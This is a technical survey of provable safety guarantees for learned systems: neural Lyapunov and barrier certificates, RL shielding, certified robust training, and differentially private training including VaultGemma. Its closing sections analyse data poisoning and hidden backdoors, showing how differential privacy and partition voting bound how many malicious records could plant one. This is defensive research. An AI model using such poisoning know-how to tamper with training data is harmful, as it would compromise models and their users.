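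Without wind, the rule u = −0.5x halves the cart's distance to the centre at each step, which cuts V(x) = x² to a quarter. If the wind adds up to 0.1, the next distance is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, which is less than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.2. The cart therefore closes in on the zone within 0.2 of the centre. A wind of up to 0.2 widens this zone to 0.4, still well inside the limits. This rule can tolerate an error in the model that breaks the clip's proof, because it steers towards the centre instead of allowing everything up to the edge.

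A barrier function proves safety without requiring the system to settle anywhere. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, state three conditions on such a function B for systems that move continuously:

- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- Wherever B is zero, the system's motion makes it fall.

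To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to take B upwards through zero, which the last condition rules out.

Lyapunov and barrier functions are certificates, so further training of the controller requires a new check.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

Finding a Lyapunov function for a complicated system is difficult, and many older methods only search among polynomials. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, represented V as a neural network and trained it alongside the controller in a loop:

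1. Gradient descent adjusts both functions to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions on a sample of states.
2. A solver searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, that state joins the training sample and the loop starts again.
4. If it finds none, the conditions hold throughout the region.

The last step counts as a proof because the solver may report false violations but never misses a real one. The search excludes a tiny ball around the resting state because rounding errors there interfere with the check.

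Chang and colleagues applied the method to systems with two to six state variables, including a pendulum and a landing aircraft. The learned controllers had regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of a standard linear controller. For the two largest systems, the researchers had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the method did not ensure that the controller's output at the intended resting state keeps the system at rest. Without that guarantee, the proof of convergence is invalid, however thorough the search for counterexamples.

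Later work replaced the general-purpose solver with software that runs on graphics processors. The software bounds the conditions over a whole box of states and splits the box if the bound is inconclusive. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) also builds V and the controller from layers with a fixed Lipschitz constant. This limits how fast V can change, so the software can verify larger boxes without splitting them. The paper's proofs cover any disturbance within a known bound.

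| System | State variables | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Wei and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | full proof, 4 seconds | full proof, 0.7 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | full proof, 21 hours | full proof, 13 seconds |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | invariance of a smaller set, 58 hours | full proof, 8 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | – | full proof, 9.5 hours |
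| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | sampled flights only | – |

The times for Wei and colleagues are for the slowest check, that V decreases, on their smallest networks. The two columns aren't a fair comparison, since the controllers and regions differ and Li and colleagues were trying to make the region of attraction as large as possible. For the pole on a cart, their region was more than 330 times larger than the previous best.

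Both columns rise steeply with the number of state variables. Halving every side of a box produces four smaller boxes in two dimensions and 256 in eight. Li and colleagues sampled more than a million flights of the twelve-variable drone, and all of them converged. The controller may well be reliable, but longer searches still often found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so V does not prove that it is.

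Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee so they can handle systems with more dimensions. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reaches ten dimensions for systems with random disturbances, but its guarantee is only probabilistic because it comes from sampled scenarios. Others try to design the network or its training to leave less for the search to check. The network in *PolarNet* (2026) has only one point where its slope is zero, whatever its weights. A second such point would break the Lyapunov condition for continuous motion, because V can't fall there. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compute the training error over whole regions instead of individual states, so an error of zero is itself a proof.

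### Proofs about a model

Each of these conditions contains the dynamics f, so each proof is about the equations assumed to describe the machine. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) tests whether verifiers can certify the stability of a drone controller. It simplifies the problem by replacing the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

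*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) learns the dynamics from data, then tightens the Lyapunov conditions to account for this error. If the learned model's prediction of the system's motion is off by at most e, and the slope of V is at most s, then the true rate of change of V differs from the predicted rate by at most s · e. V is therefore sure to decrease if the predicted decrease exceeds s · e everywhere. This is the same adjustment as tightening the cart's clip by 0.1. Finding e is difficult because measurements show the model's error only at the sampled states. Bounding the error between those states requires an assumption about how quickly the real dynamics can change. Proposals to prove general-purpose AI safe using a "world model" depend on the same kind of bound for a much larger system.

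### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, so it will normally try some dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a separate component called a shield. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision or replaces the agent's choice when that choice would break a stated rule. Because the guarantee comes from the shield, it covers any agent used with it, trained or untrained.

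Building a shield with a long-term guarantee traditionally requires a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. From this, a program can calculate each state's minimum risk, which is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from there. Suppose the total risk may not exceed 5%, and an action has a 90% chance of leading to a state with a minimum risk of 1% and a 10% chance of leading to one with a minimum risk of 30%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, so the shield can allow the action. But it can't allow another 5% risk after every step, because the risks would accumulate. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore carries a risk budget from one step to the next. In this example, the worse state needs a budget of at least 30%, which leaves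 at most 2.2% for the better one.

In a computer game, the model can be exact. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically generates the model from grid-world games, including one where the agent has a 10% chance of slipping on tiles near lava. Outside such games, developers usually have to estimate the probabilities.

If an action has never led to a crash in 1,000 trials, the simplest estimate of its crash probability is zero, and a shield that relies on that estimate will allow the action without limit. But the standard 95% confidence interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, includes crash probabilities up to 0.37% per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash in 100 attempts would be 31%.

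Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore calculate an interval for every probability and build the shield for the worst values in those intervals. With 95% confidence over the sampled data, every policy the shield allows meets the safety threshold. They tested the method on a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, using from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Their shields met the threshold throughout, whereas shields built on simple estimates often missed it with small or moderate numbers of samples. However, the intervals can be too wide for any shield to exist when data are scarce, and even a workable shield may greatly reduce the agent's reward.

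This method still needs prior knowledge because no number of trials can show that a transition is impossible. The developer must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for those that do. In the experiments, the samples came from a simulator of the same environment in which the agent was later trained and evaluated. If a robot's simulator differed from the real world, the 95% figure would not account for the difference.

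Other researchers try to do without a complete model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a network called a critic to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checks only one step ahead, but this result is experimental and relies on a learned estimate. *ProSh* (2025) proves a guarantee for a shield with a learned critic, though only in environments without randomness. The guarantee depends on how accurately the critic estimates risk, so the developer needs a bound on the critic's error instead of a model of the environment.

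## Can training be steered towards networks that a verifier can prove safe?

Certified training applies the approach Kranzlmüller and colleagues used for barrier functions to classifiers. At each step, the developer computes a provable upper bound on the damage any permitted perturbation could do, and gradient descent lowers that bound. The aim is to produce a network that is easier to check with a verifier, a program that tries to prove a stated property of a finished network. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) note in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that, for ordinary networks, fast verifiers can prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail.

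### An upper bound on the worst case

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network's scores fit the correct category. The worst-case loss on an image is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can produce. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so developers approximate it. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst perturbation it finds, while certified training uses a number that no perturbation can exceed:

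> loss under the attack found ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from provable bounds

If training makes the provable bound low enough, no harmful perturbation remains.

Most of this research lets every pixel change by up to ε at the same time. With ε = 8/255, each pixel can change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 numbers, the whole change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. Lipschitz certificates usually limit the Euclidean length instead, so their radii can't be compared directly with values of ε.

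### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that a very cheap bound is enough to train such networks. It gives every number in the network an interval with a centre μ and a half-width r. For an input pixel, μ is the pixel's value and r is ε. The intervals then pass through the network:

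1. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns the centres into Wμ + b and the half-widths into |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs.
2. A ReLU applies max(0, z) to both ends of each interval.
3. After the last layer, the correct category gets the lower end of its interval as its score, and every other category gets its upper end. The usual loss formula, applied to these pessimistic scores, gives the upper bound.

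Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a is within 0.1 of 0.5 and b is within 0.1 of 0.2. The total's range has centre 1.4 and half-width 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the total lies between 0.9 and 1.9. The half-widths add despite the minus sign because the total is largest when a is largest and b is smallest.

The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues had to start training at ε = 0 and raise it slowly while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. Training this way reduced the share of CIFAR-10 test images without a proof at ε = 8/255 from 78.2%, the previous best, to 68.0%. They also trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. That network certified 6.1% of the images at ε = 1/255, whereas a classifier that always gives the same answer would certify 0.1%.

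### What intervals lose

If two identical units both compute ReLU(x + 1) and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is 0 for every x. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, interval arithmetic bounds each unit between 0.9 and 1.1. It then bounds the output between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, because it allows one unit to be at its lowest while the other is at its highest, even though both depend on the same x. *ReluDiff* (2020) gives a more extreme example. For x between −1 and 1, the difference 2.1x − 2x never exceeds 0.1 in size, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of 4.1.

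Training can remove some of this slack. If the output is p times one unit minus q times the other, the true half-width of its range is 0.1 × |p − q|, while the interval's half-width is 0.1 × (|p| + |q|). When p and q are equal, shrinking both to zero leaves the function unchanged and makes the interval exact. Gradient descent on the interval loss therefore favours networks that rely less on cancellation. Gowal and colleagues found that their networks adapted during training until the intervals were fairly tight.

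Interval bounds are exact for a single-output network with non-negative weights, such as a monotone malware detector. The output is lowest when every input is at its lower end and highest when every input is at its upper end, and interval propagation computes those two outputs. But non-negative weights rule out many useful functions, and discouraging cancellation probably limits the network in a similar, milder way.

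### A theorem about the training process

Nothing so far ensures that gradient descent will get the interval loss down. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that it does under certain conditions. Their network has m hidden units and sorts inputs into two categories by the sign of

> f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aᵣ · ReLU(wᵣ · x)

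The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The starting weights wᵣ are random draws from a normal distribution. Each aᵣ is randomly 1 or −1, and training never changes it.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- Pixel values lie between ε and 1, no image is close to all zeros, and no permitted perturbation can turn two training images into multiples of each other.
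- ε is small enough, and m large enough, for the number of images n, the number of pixels d and the accepted failure probability δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, training then reaches zero robust training error, meaning that intervals prove every training image is classified correctly under every permitted perturbation. This is a full training guarantee because it covers all datasets of a stated kind and the probability is over the random starting weights. It holds before anyone trains a network or runs a verifier. However, it applies only to the training images and does not bound errors on new ones.

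The proof tracks uᵢ, the lower end of the interval for the correct answer's margin on image i. Once uᵢ is positive, the interval proves that the image is robust. Under gradient flow, how fast the margins change depends on an n-by-n matrix H, whose entries measure how much a weight change that helps one image also helps another. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2, where λ₀ is its expected value at the start, the loss shrinks at least as fast as a constant times exp(−λ₀t/2). In a wide network, each unit's weights move by at most nt/√m by time t. Few units therefore switch between zero and positive, and H stays close to its starting value.

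For larger ε, extra width stops helping. A wider network adds up more half-widths, so its initial interval loss contains a term proportional to ε√m, and training takes correspondingly longer. The time over which the proof can control H also grows like √m. The proof works only if ε is small enough that this time grows faster than the training time needed.

The permitted perturbation size ε is at most a constant times δ²λ₀²/(d^2.5 · n³). For n = 10,000 images of d = 784 pixels, the denominator is about 2 × 10¹⁹, and λ₀ can't exceed a few hundred, so ε has to be below about 10⁻¹⁴ times that constant. By comparison, changing a pixel by one brightness level is a perturbation of about 0.004. The theorem therefore shows that such guarantees are possible, but only for perturbations too small to matter in practice.

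Experiments suggest that training does become difficult at large ε, though they also show it working far beyond the proven range. Wang and colleagues trained networks of this kind to tell handwritten twos from fives. At ε = 0.04, the robust training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units. At larger values of ε, training got stuck at an error near 50%, no better than guessing.

### What no network can make intervals prove

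Mirman and colleagues looked for limits that no amount of training could overcome. They considered three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one category and 0 in the other. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, puts the category boundaries at −1 and 1, so it is robust around each point at every radius below 1. But around 0, at radius a, interval analysis bounds each ReLU between 0 and a. This gives the output a lower bound of 1 − 2a instead of the true minimum, 1 − a, so the proof fails once a reaches 0.5.

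Other networks do better, but Mirman and colleagues prove that intervals cannot verify robustness at every radius below 1 for any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape. A network that is robust at all these radii must output 0 at both −1 and 1. Whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, some input interval strictly between them produces an output interval containing that value. Here that value is 0, so the proof fails at some radius below 1.

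The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. For nine or more points spaced 2 apart with alternating categories, interval analysis cannot prove robustness at radius 0.5 for any such network, although one hidden layer is enough to classify any number of such points robustly. With two hidden layers, networks that can be analysed with intervals can approximate any continuous function.

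Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but it seems at best a partial one. Their theorem for deep networks concerns radii right up to the point where regions of different categories meet, and a deeper network can still satisfy any one radius below that point.

### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

Many verifiers use tighter bounds than intervals. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and carry the bounds back to the input as linear functions of x. In the subtraction example, (x + 1) − (x + 1) then cancels to exactly 0. One would expect training with such bounds to certify more images, but Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found the opposite. They trained the same small convolutional network on handwritten digits with five kinds of bound and tested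 it at ε = 0.3:

| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tightness score reflects how many images each bound certifies on an ordinary network as ε grows. Intervals also did better in nearly every test on three more image datasets.

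The explanation has to lie in the optimisation. If one bound is always tighter than another, it certifies everything the looser one does on any given network, so a perfect optimiser could never do worse with it. Jovanović and colleagues point to two obstacles for gradient descent. The first is that the loss can jump. CROWN bounds a ReLU from below with whichever of two lines fits better, and a tiny change in a weight can switch the line. In their three-layer example, this drops a bound from 1 to 0, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect the drop.

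The other obstacle is sensitivity. As the first layer's weights move along a line, interval bounds are piecewise linear, but bounds from DeepZ and CROWN are ratios of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 with three linear layers of 100 units each. Such functions have many local optima where training can get stuck.

The best evidence that jumps matter comes from a test in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened interval bounds. A smooth loosened version certified 80.0% of digits. Of two strictly tighter versions, the one with a few jumps certified 81.8%, while the one with very many jumps certified only 57.0%. Attempts to repair bounds that are tighter than intervals did not produce a version that beat intervals, because removing jumps or sensitivity usually made the bounds looser or caused another problem.

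*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) keeps the bounds unchanged but smooths the loss by averaging it over random changes to the weights. With this smoothing, training with tight bounds outperformed the best earlier methods on the same architecture in many settings. The paradox therefore probably comes from using gradient descent on unsmoothed losses rather than from tight bounds themselves.

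### Mixed losses and stronger verifiers

Most recent methods keep the loose intervals but reduce their influence. A typical loss, called MTL-IBP, is

> (1 − α) · loss under attack + α · interval loss

where α is between 0 and 1. This mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value proves nothing. The proof has to come afterwards from a more powerful verifier.

One widely used verifier is α,β-CROWN, which also checks Lyapunov conditions for controllers. It starts by computing CROWN-type linear bounds. If these are inconclusive, it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and analyzes the two cases separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. With unlimited time it would find a proof or a counterexample for every image, but the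 number of cases can double with each split.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same design that has already gone through adversarial training. CC-Dist, introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains it to give the teacher's answers even when an attack has altered the image.

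Melis and colleagues compare published results on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
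| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

AD-CERT and CC-Dist both use a ReLU network with seven layers, most of them convolutional. Melis and colleagues verified theirs with α,β-CROWN, while De Palma used OVAL, a similar verifier, for up to 600 seconds per image. SortNet instead uses a special architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its certified accuracy is clearly higher at ε = 8/255, where the interval-based methods barely differ from each other.

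Little of the remaining gap now comes from the verifier. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, AD-CERT's network withstood a strong set of attacks on 68.4% of test images, so at most 3.3% were robust but unproven. Most of the gap comes from making the network verifiable. AD-CERT's teacher network classified 88.7% of unaltered images correctly and withstood the attacks on 72.4%, but α,β-CROWN could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

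CC-Dist also works on larger data, but with low accuracy. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma reports 28.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255.

### How reliable are the comparisons?

A developer can usually trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy by changing α or other settings, so a table with one pair of accuracies per method depends on which settings each researcher chose. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) criticised comparing methods this way in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They ran an automated search over the settings of several methods and compared each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can rise without lowering the other.

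Older methods performed better than their published results had suggested. CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with linear bounds, gained nearly six percentage points of clean accuracy over its best published result on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points on both measures. At ε = 8/255, every method tested, including plain intervals from 2018, contributed to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

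They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images, every front became worse, so published accuracies are probably too high for new images. Certificates for individual images remain valid.

Small differences in the table therefore mean little. AD-CERT leads the best earlier ReLU method by an average of 0.37 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, it certified 59.8% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, almost five points below De Palma's figure. The improvement of about nine points over plain intervals at that radius is harder to dismiss, although better tuning would shrink it too.

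Long verification times were also mostly unnecessary. Cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 left the fronts unchanged and reduced total verification time for MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Certificates for text of any length

A recurrent network reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates a state of fixed size. Verifiers usually treat each token as another layer, so the computation grows with the text's length. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examines when intervals can cover texts of unlimited length.

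In the simplest case, each number h in the state follows the rule h ← a · h + u, where a is between 0 and 1 and u comes from the current token. If a perturbation can move u by up to 0.01 and a is fixed at 0.9, the half-width of the interval for h follows r ← 0.9r + 0.01 and never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the text is. The same calculation showed that the cart stays near the centre of its track in a steady wind. In Mamba, a well-known network of this type, a also depends on the text, so a has its own interval, but the half-width for h still settles.

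Other recurrent networks rotate their state, and intervals can then fail completely. Xie and Alanwar give an example in which the state is two numbers, and each step rotates it and shrinks its length by 15%. An upright box has to be larger than the rotated box it encloses, so the sides grow by a factor of 1.2 per step before new perturbations are added. After 100 steps the box is about 200 million times as wide as the perturbation, while the true state stays within five times the perturbation's size. Discs avoid this problem because rotating a disc doesn't change its shape. Intervals also widened quickly in the older LSTM and GRU designs, and certified nothing once the altered token was 128 or more tokens from the end.

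Training on short texts can also lower the interval loss without making the network any more robust on long ones. In Mamba and a related design called minGRU, each input to a number in the state is multiplied by roughly 1 − a, so training can shrink the intervals on short texts by pushing a towards 1. With a = 0.9999, an interval's half-width reaches only about 5% of its final value after 500 tokens. Xie and Alanwar address this by computing the loss from bounds that already cover texts of unlimited length.

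They tested it on film reviews, where an attacker could replace each word with one of up to eight near-synonyms. Before each review came another text, which allowed the same substitutions and could repeat any number of times. A minGRU-type network classified 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly, and 72.2% of reviews had certificates that covered every number of repetitions. With Mamba, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

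These networks had only two layers of width 64 and no pretraining. The training also capped how long they could retain information, and after 4,096 neutral words they held no detectable trace of the review. The certificates also depend heavily on the repetition. The minGRU-type network's answer could be proved unchanged for 75.7% of reviews when the preceding text was one neutral word repeated any number of times, but for none when the text could be any sequence drawn from a set of eight words.

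## Which guarantees hold for a training run whatever the network learns?

Some guarantees depend only on how much each training example can contribute to an update, or on how the finished model scores on data kept out of training. The same proof therefore works for networks of any size, and developers have already applied such proofs to language models. Certified training, by contrast, has to track bounds through every layer, and the bounds loosen as networks get deeper.

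### Differential privacy

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, including personal information. Differential privacy limits this by limiting the influence of any single record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call two datasets adjacent if one contains a single record that the other lacks. A training process A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

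> Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probability is over the random choices made in training. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Leaving δ aside, an outcome that has a 1% chance without someone's record has at most a 7.4% chance with it. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the chance with the record is at least about 0.14%. An observer who starts out 50% sure that the record was in the data can become at most 88% sure, however closely they study the weights.

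The term δ allows a small probability that the factor fails to hold. Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping δ below 1/N, where N is the number of records, because a process that published one random record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N.

The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the training algorithm, has the final weights and controls every other record in the dataset.

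### Clipping and noise

A developer could train a model normally and then add noise to the final weights. But there is no useful general bound on how far one record can move those weights, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues instead limit each record's influence at every step of gradient descent. Their algorithm is called DP-SGD:

1. Draw a random batch that includes each training example with probability q.
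2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights in the opposite direction.
6. Add this step's loss of privacy to a running total.

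With C = 1, for instance, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).

After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. How well the noise hides a change of that size depends only on σ. The proof doesn't depend on the number of layers, the activation function or how well the network learns. The rule for adding up privacy losses across steps holds even though each step starts from weights that already depend on the data.

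Adding up the worst-case privacy loss of every step would overstate the total, because the loss is very unlikely to be near its worst at every one of thousands of steps. Abadi and colleagues define the privacy loss of an outcome as the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under two adjacent datasets. They bound the average of e^(λ · loss) for various values of λ. The logarithms of these averages add up over the steps, and a standard inequality converts the sum into ε and δ. As a result, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

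For 10,000 training steps with a sampling rate of q = 1%, a noise level of σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the method in "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" gives ε = 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. Apart from the small allowance δ, this lowers the bound on how much adding or removing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome from more than 11,000 to about 3.5 for the same training run.

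As *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes, the guarantee applies to the released weights, so any later use of the model is post-processing. People can query the model, compress it or train it further on other data without weakening the protection of the original records, provided nobody uses those records again. The guarantee assumes that the code samples, clips and adds noise correctly. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, says these steps are difficult to implement and audit.

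### VaultGemma

Most private training of language models happens during fine-tuning, when a developer continues training an existing model on a smaller dataset, so it protects only that smaller dataset. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with one billion weights, using DP-SGD from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Private training needs very large batches. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences per step, for 100,000 steps, with σ = 0.61. Noise of that size in a billion entries forms a vector about 19,400 · C long. The sum of 518,000 gradients, each clipped to a length of at most C, can be up to 518,000 · C long, though it is normally much shorter because the gradients point in different directions. With a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about twenty times as long as the longest possible sum.

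The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, each of which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. A person whose details appear in many sequences gets much weaker protection. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record.

The value of δ is also less reassuring than it looks. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about N = 13 billion sequences, so δ is roughly 1/N and not clearly below it. The same run satisfies the definition for smaller values of δ, but with a larger ε.

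VaultGemma scores far below Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, and is closer to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

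The developers also tested for memorisation. They took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced no passages that they could detect, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some, at least approximately.

No larger open model with fully private pretraining seems to have followed VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its privately pretrained example. Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights, according to *JAX-Privacy*. The obstacles to larger models are cost and quality, not the proof. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how compute, privacy and quality trade off. A refined version of its method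 predicted VaultGemma's final training loss to within 1%.

### Secrets and ordinary facts

Suppose a model trained without someone's seven-digit phone number would produce it by chance once in ten million attempts. If the number appeared in one of VaultGemma's training sequences, the probability that VaultGemma produces it is at most about 7.4 in ten million, counting the randomness of both training and answering. If the number appeared in seven sequences, the limit rises to about 12%.

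The same inequality applies to any fact that only one sequence mentions, whether it is a secret or useful knowledge such as the date of a treaty. The guarantee therefore entails some loss of factual knowledge.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models tend to state false facts instead of leaving such facts out. The researchers asked models to write Wikipedia articles from a title, split each article into single claims, and had another model check the claims against the real article. On AI topics, the checking model found support for 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims and 51.9% of Gemma 3 1B's. On science topics, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. GPT-2 nearly matched VaultGemma on science topics, at 39.1%, even though those articles were written after GPT-2's training and were probably in VaultGemma's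 training data.

In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass, but with enough noise to bring ε to 13 or below, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times per pass. These thresholds probably don't carry over to VaultGemma, whose batches were far larger, but the experiment shows how strongly noise can suppress a repeated fact.

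Fine-tuning has the same problem, even with weak privacy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on Wikipedia articles about AI products newer than its original training data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With ε = 16 the share was 33.8%, and with ε = 8 it was 31.6%, slightly below the model's starting point. Both privacy guarantees are weak, since e⁸ is about 3,000 and e¹⁶ is about nine million.

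### Poisoned data

Differential privacy also limits how much an attacker can change the outcome of training by tampering with the data. The definition covers every set of outcomes, including those where the trained model has a hidden backdoor. If a backdoor has a small probability p with clean data, one malicious record can raise that probability to at most e^ε · p + δ.

For several records, one applies the definition repeatedly, changing one record at a time. The factor for k records is then e^(kε). This is how the bound develops at ε = 2 for an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance under clean data, leaving δ aside:

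| Malicious records | Largest factor | Bound on the outcome's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 6 | 163,000 | 16% |
| 10 | about 5 × 10⁸ | above 100% |

The last bound is vacuous, since no probability can exceed 100%. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an attack with ten records, though ten may not be enough for one. An attacker who can publish web pages can easily produce ten records. To keep the factor at 7.4 for 1,000 records, a developer would need ε = 0.002 for each record, which takes roughly a thousand times as much noise as ε = 2.

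The bound also depends on p, which differential privacy does not limit. Private training on clean data could still produce a dangerous model half the time. The inequality supports a safety argument only if someone shows by other means that p is small.

### Bounding the effect of more records

Deep Partition Aggregation can handle far more malicious records. It splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote. Each added record goes into only one part, so it can change only one model's vote and reduce the winner's lead by at most two. If 3,000 models vote 2,000 to 1,000, 499 malicious records can't change the result. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the models learn, but each model is trained on only 1/3,000 of the data, and the developer has to store and run all of them.

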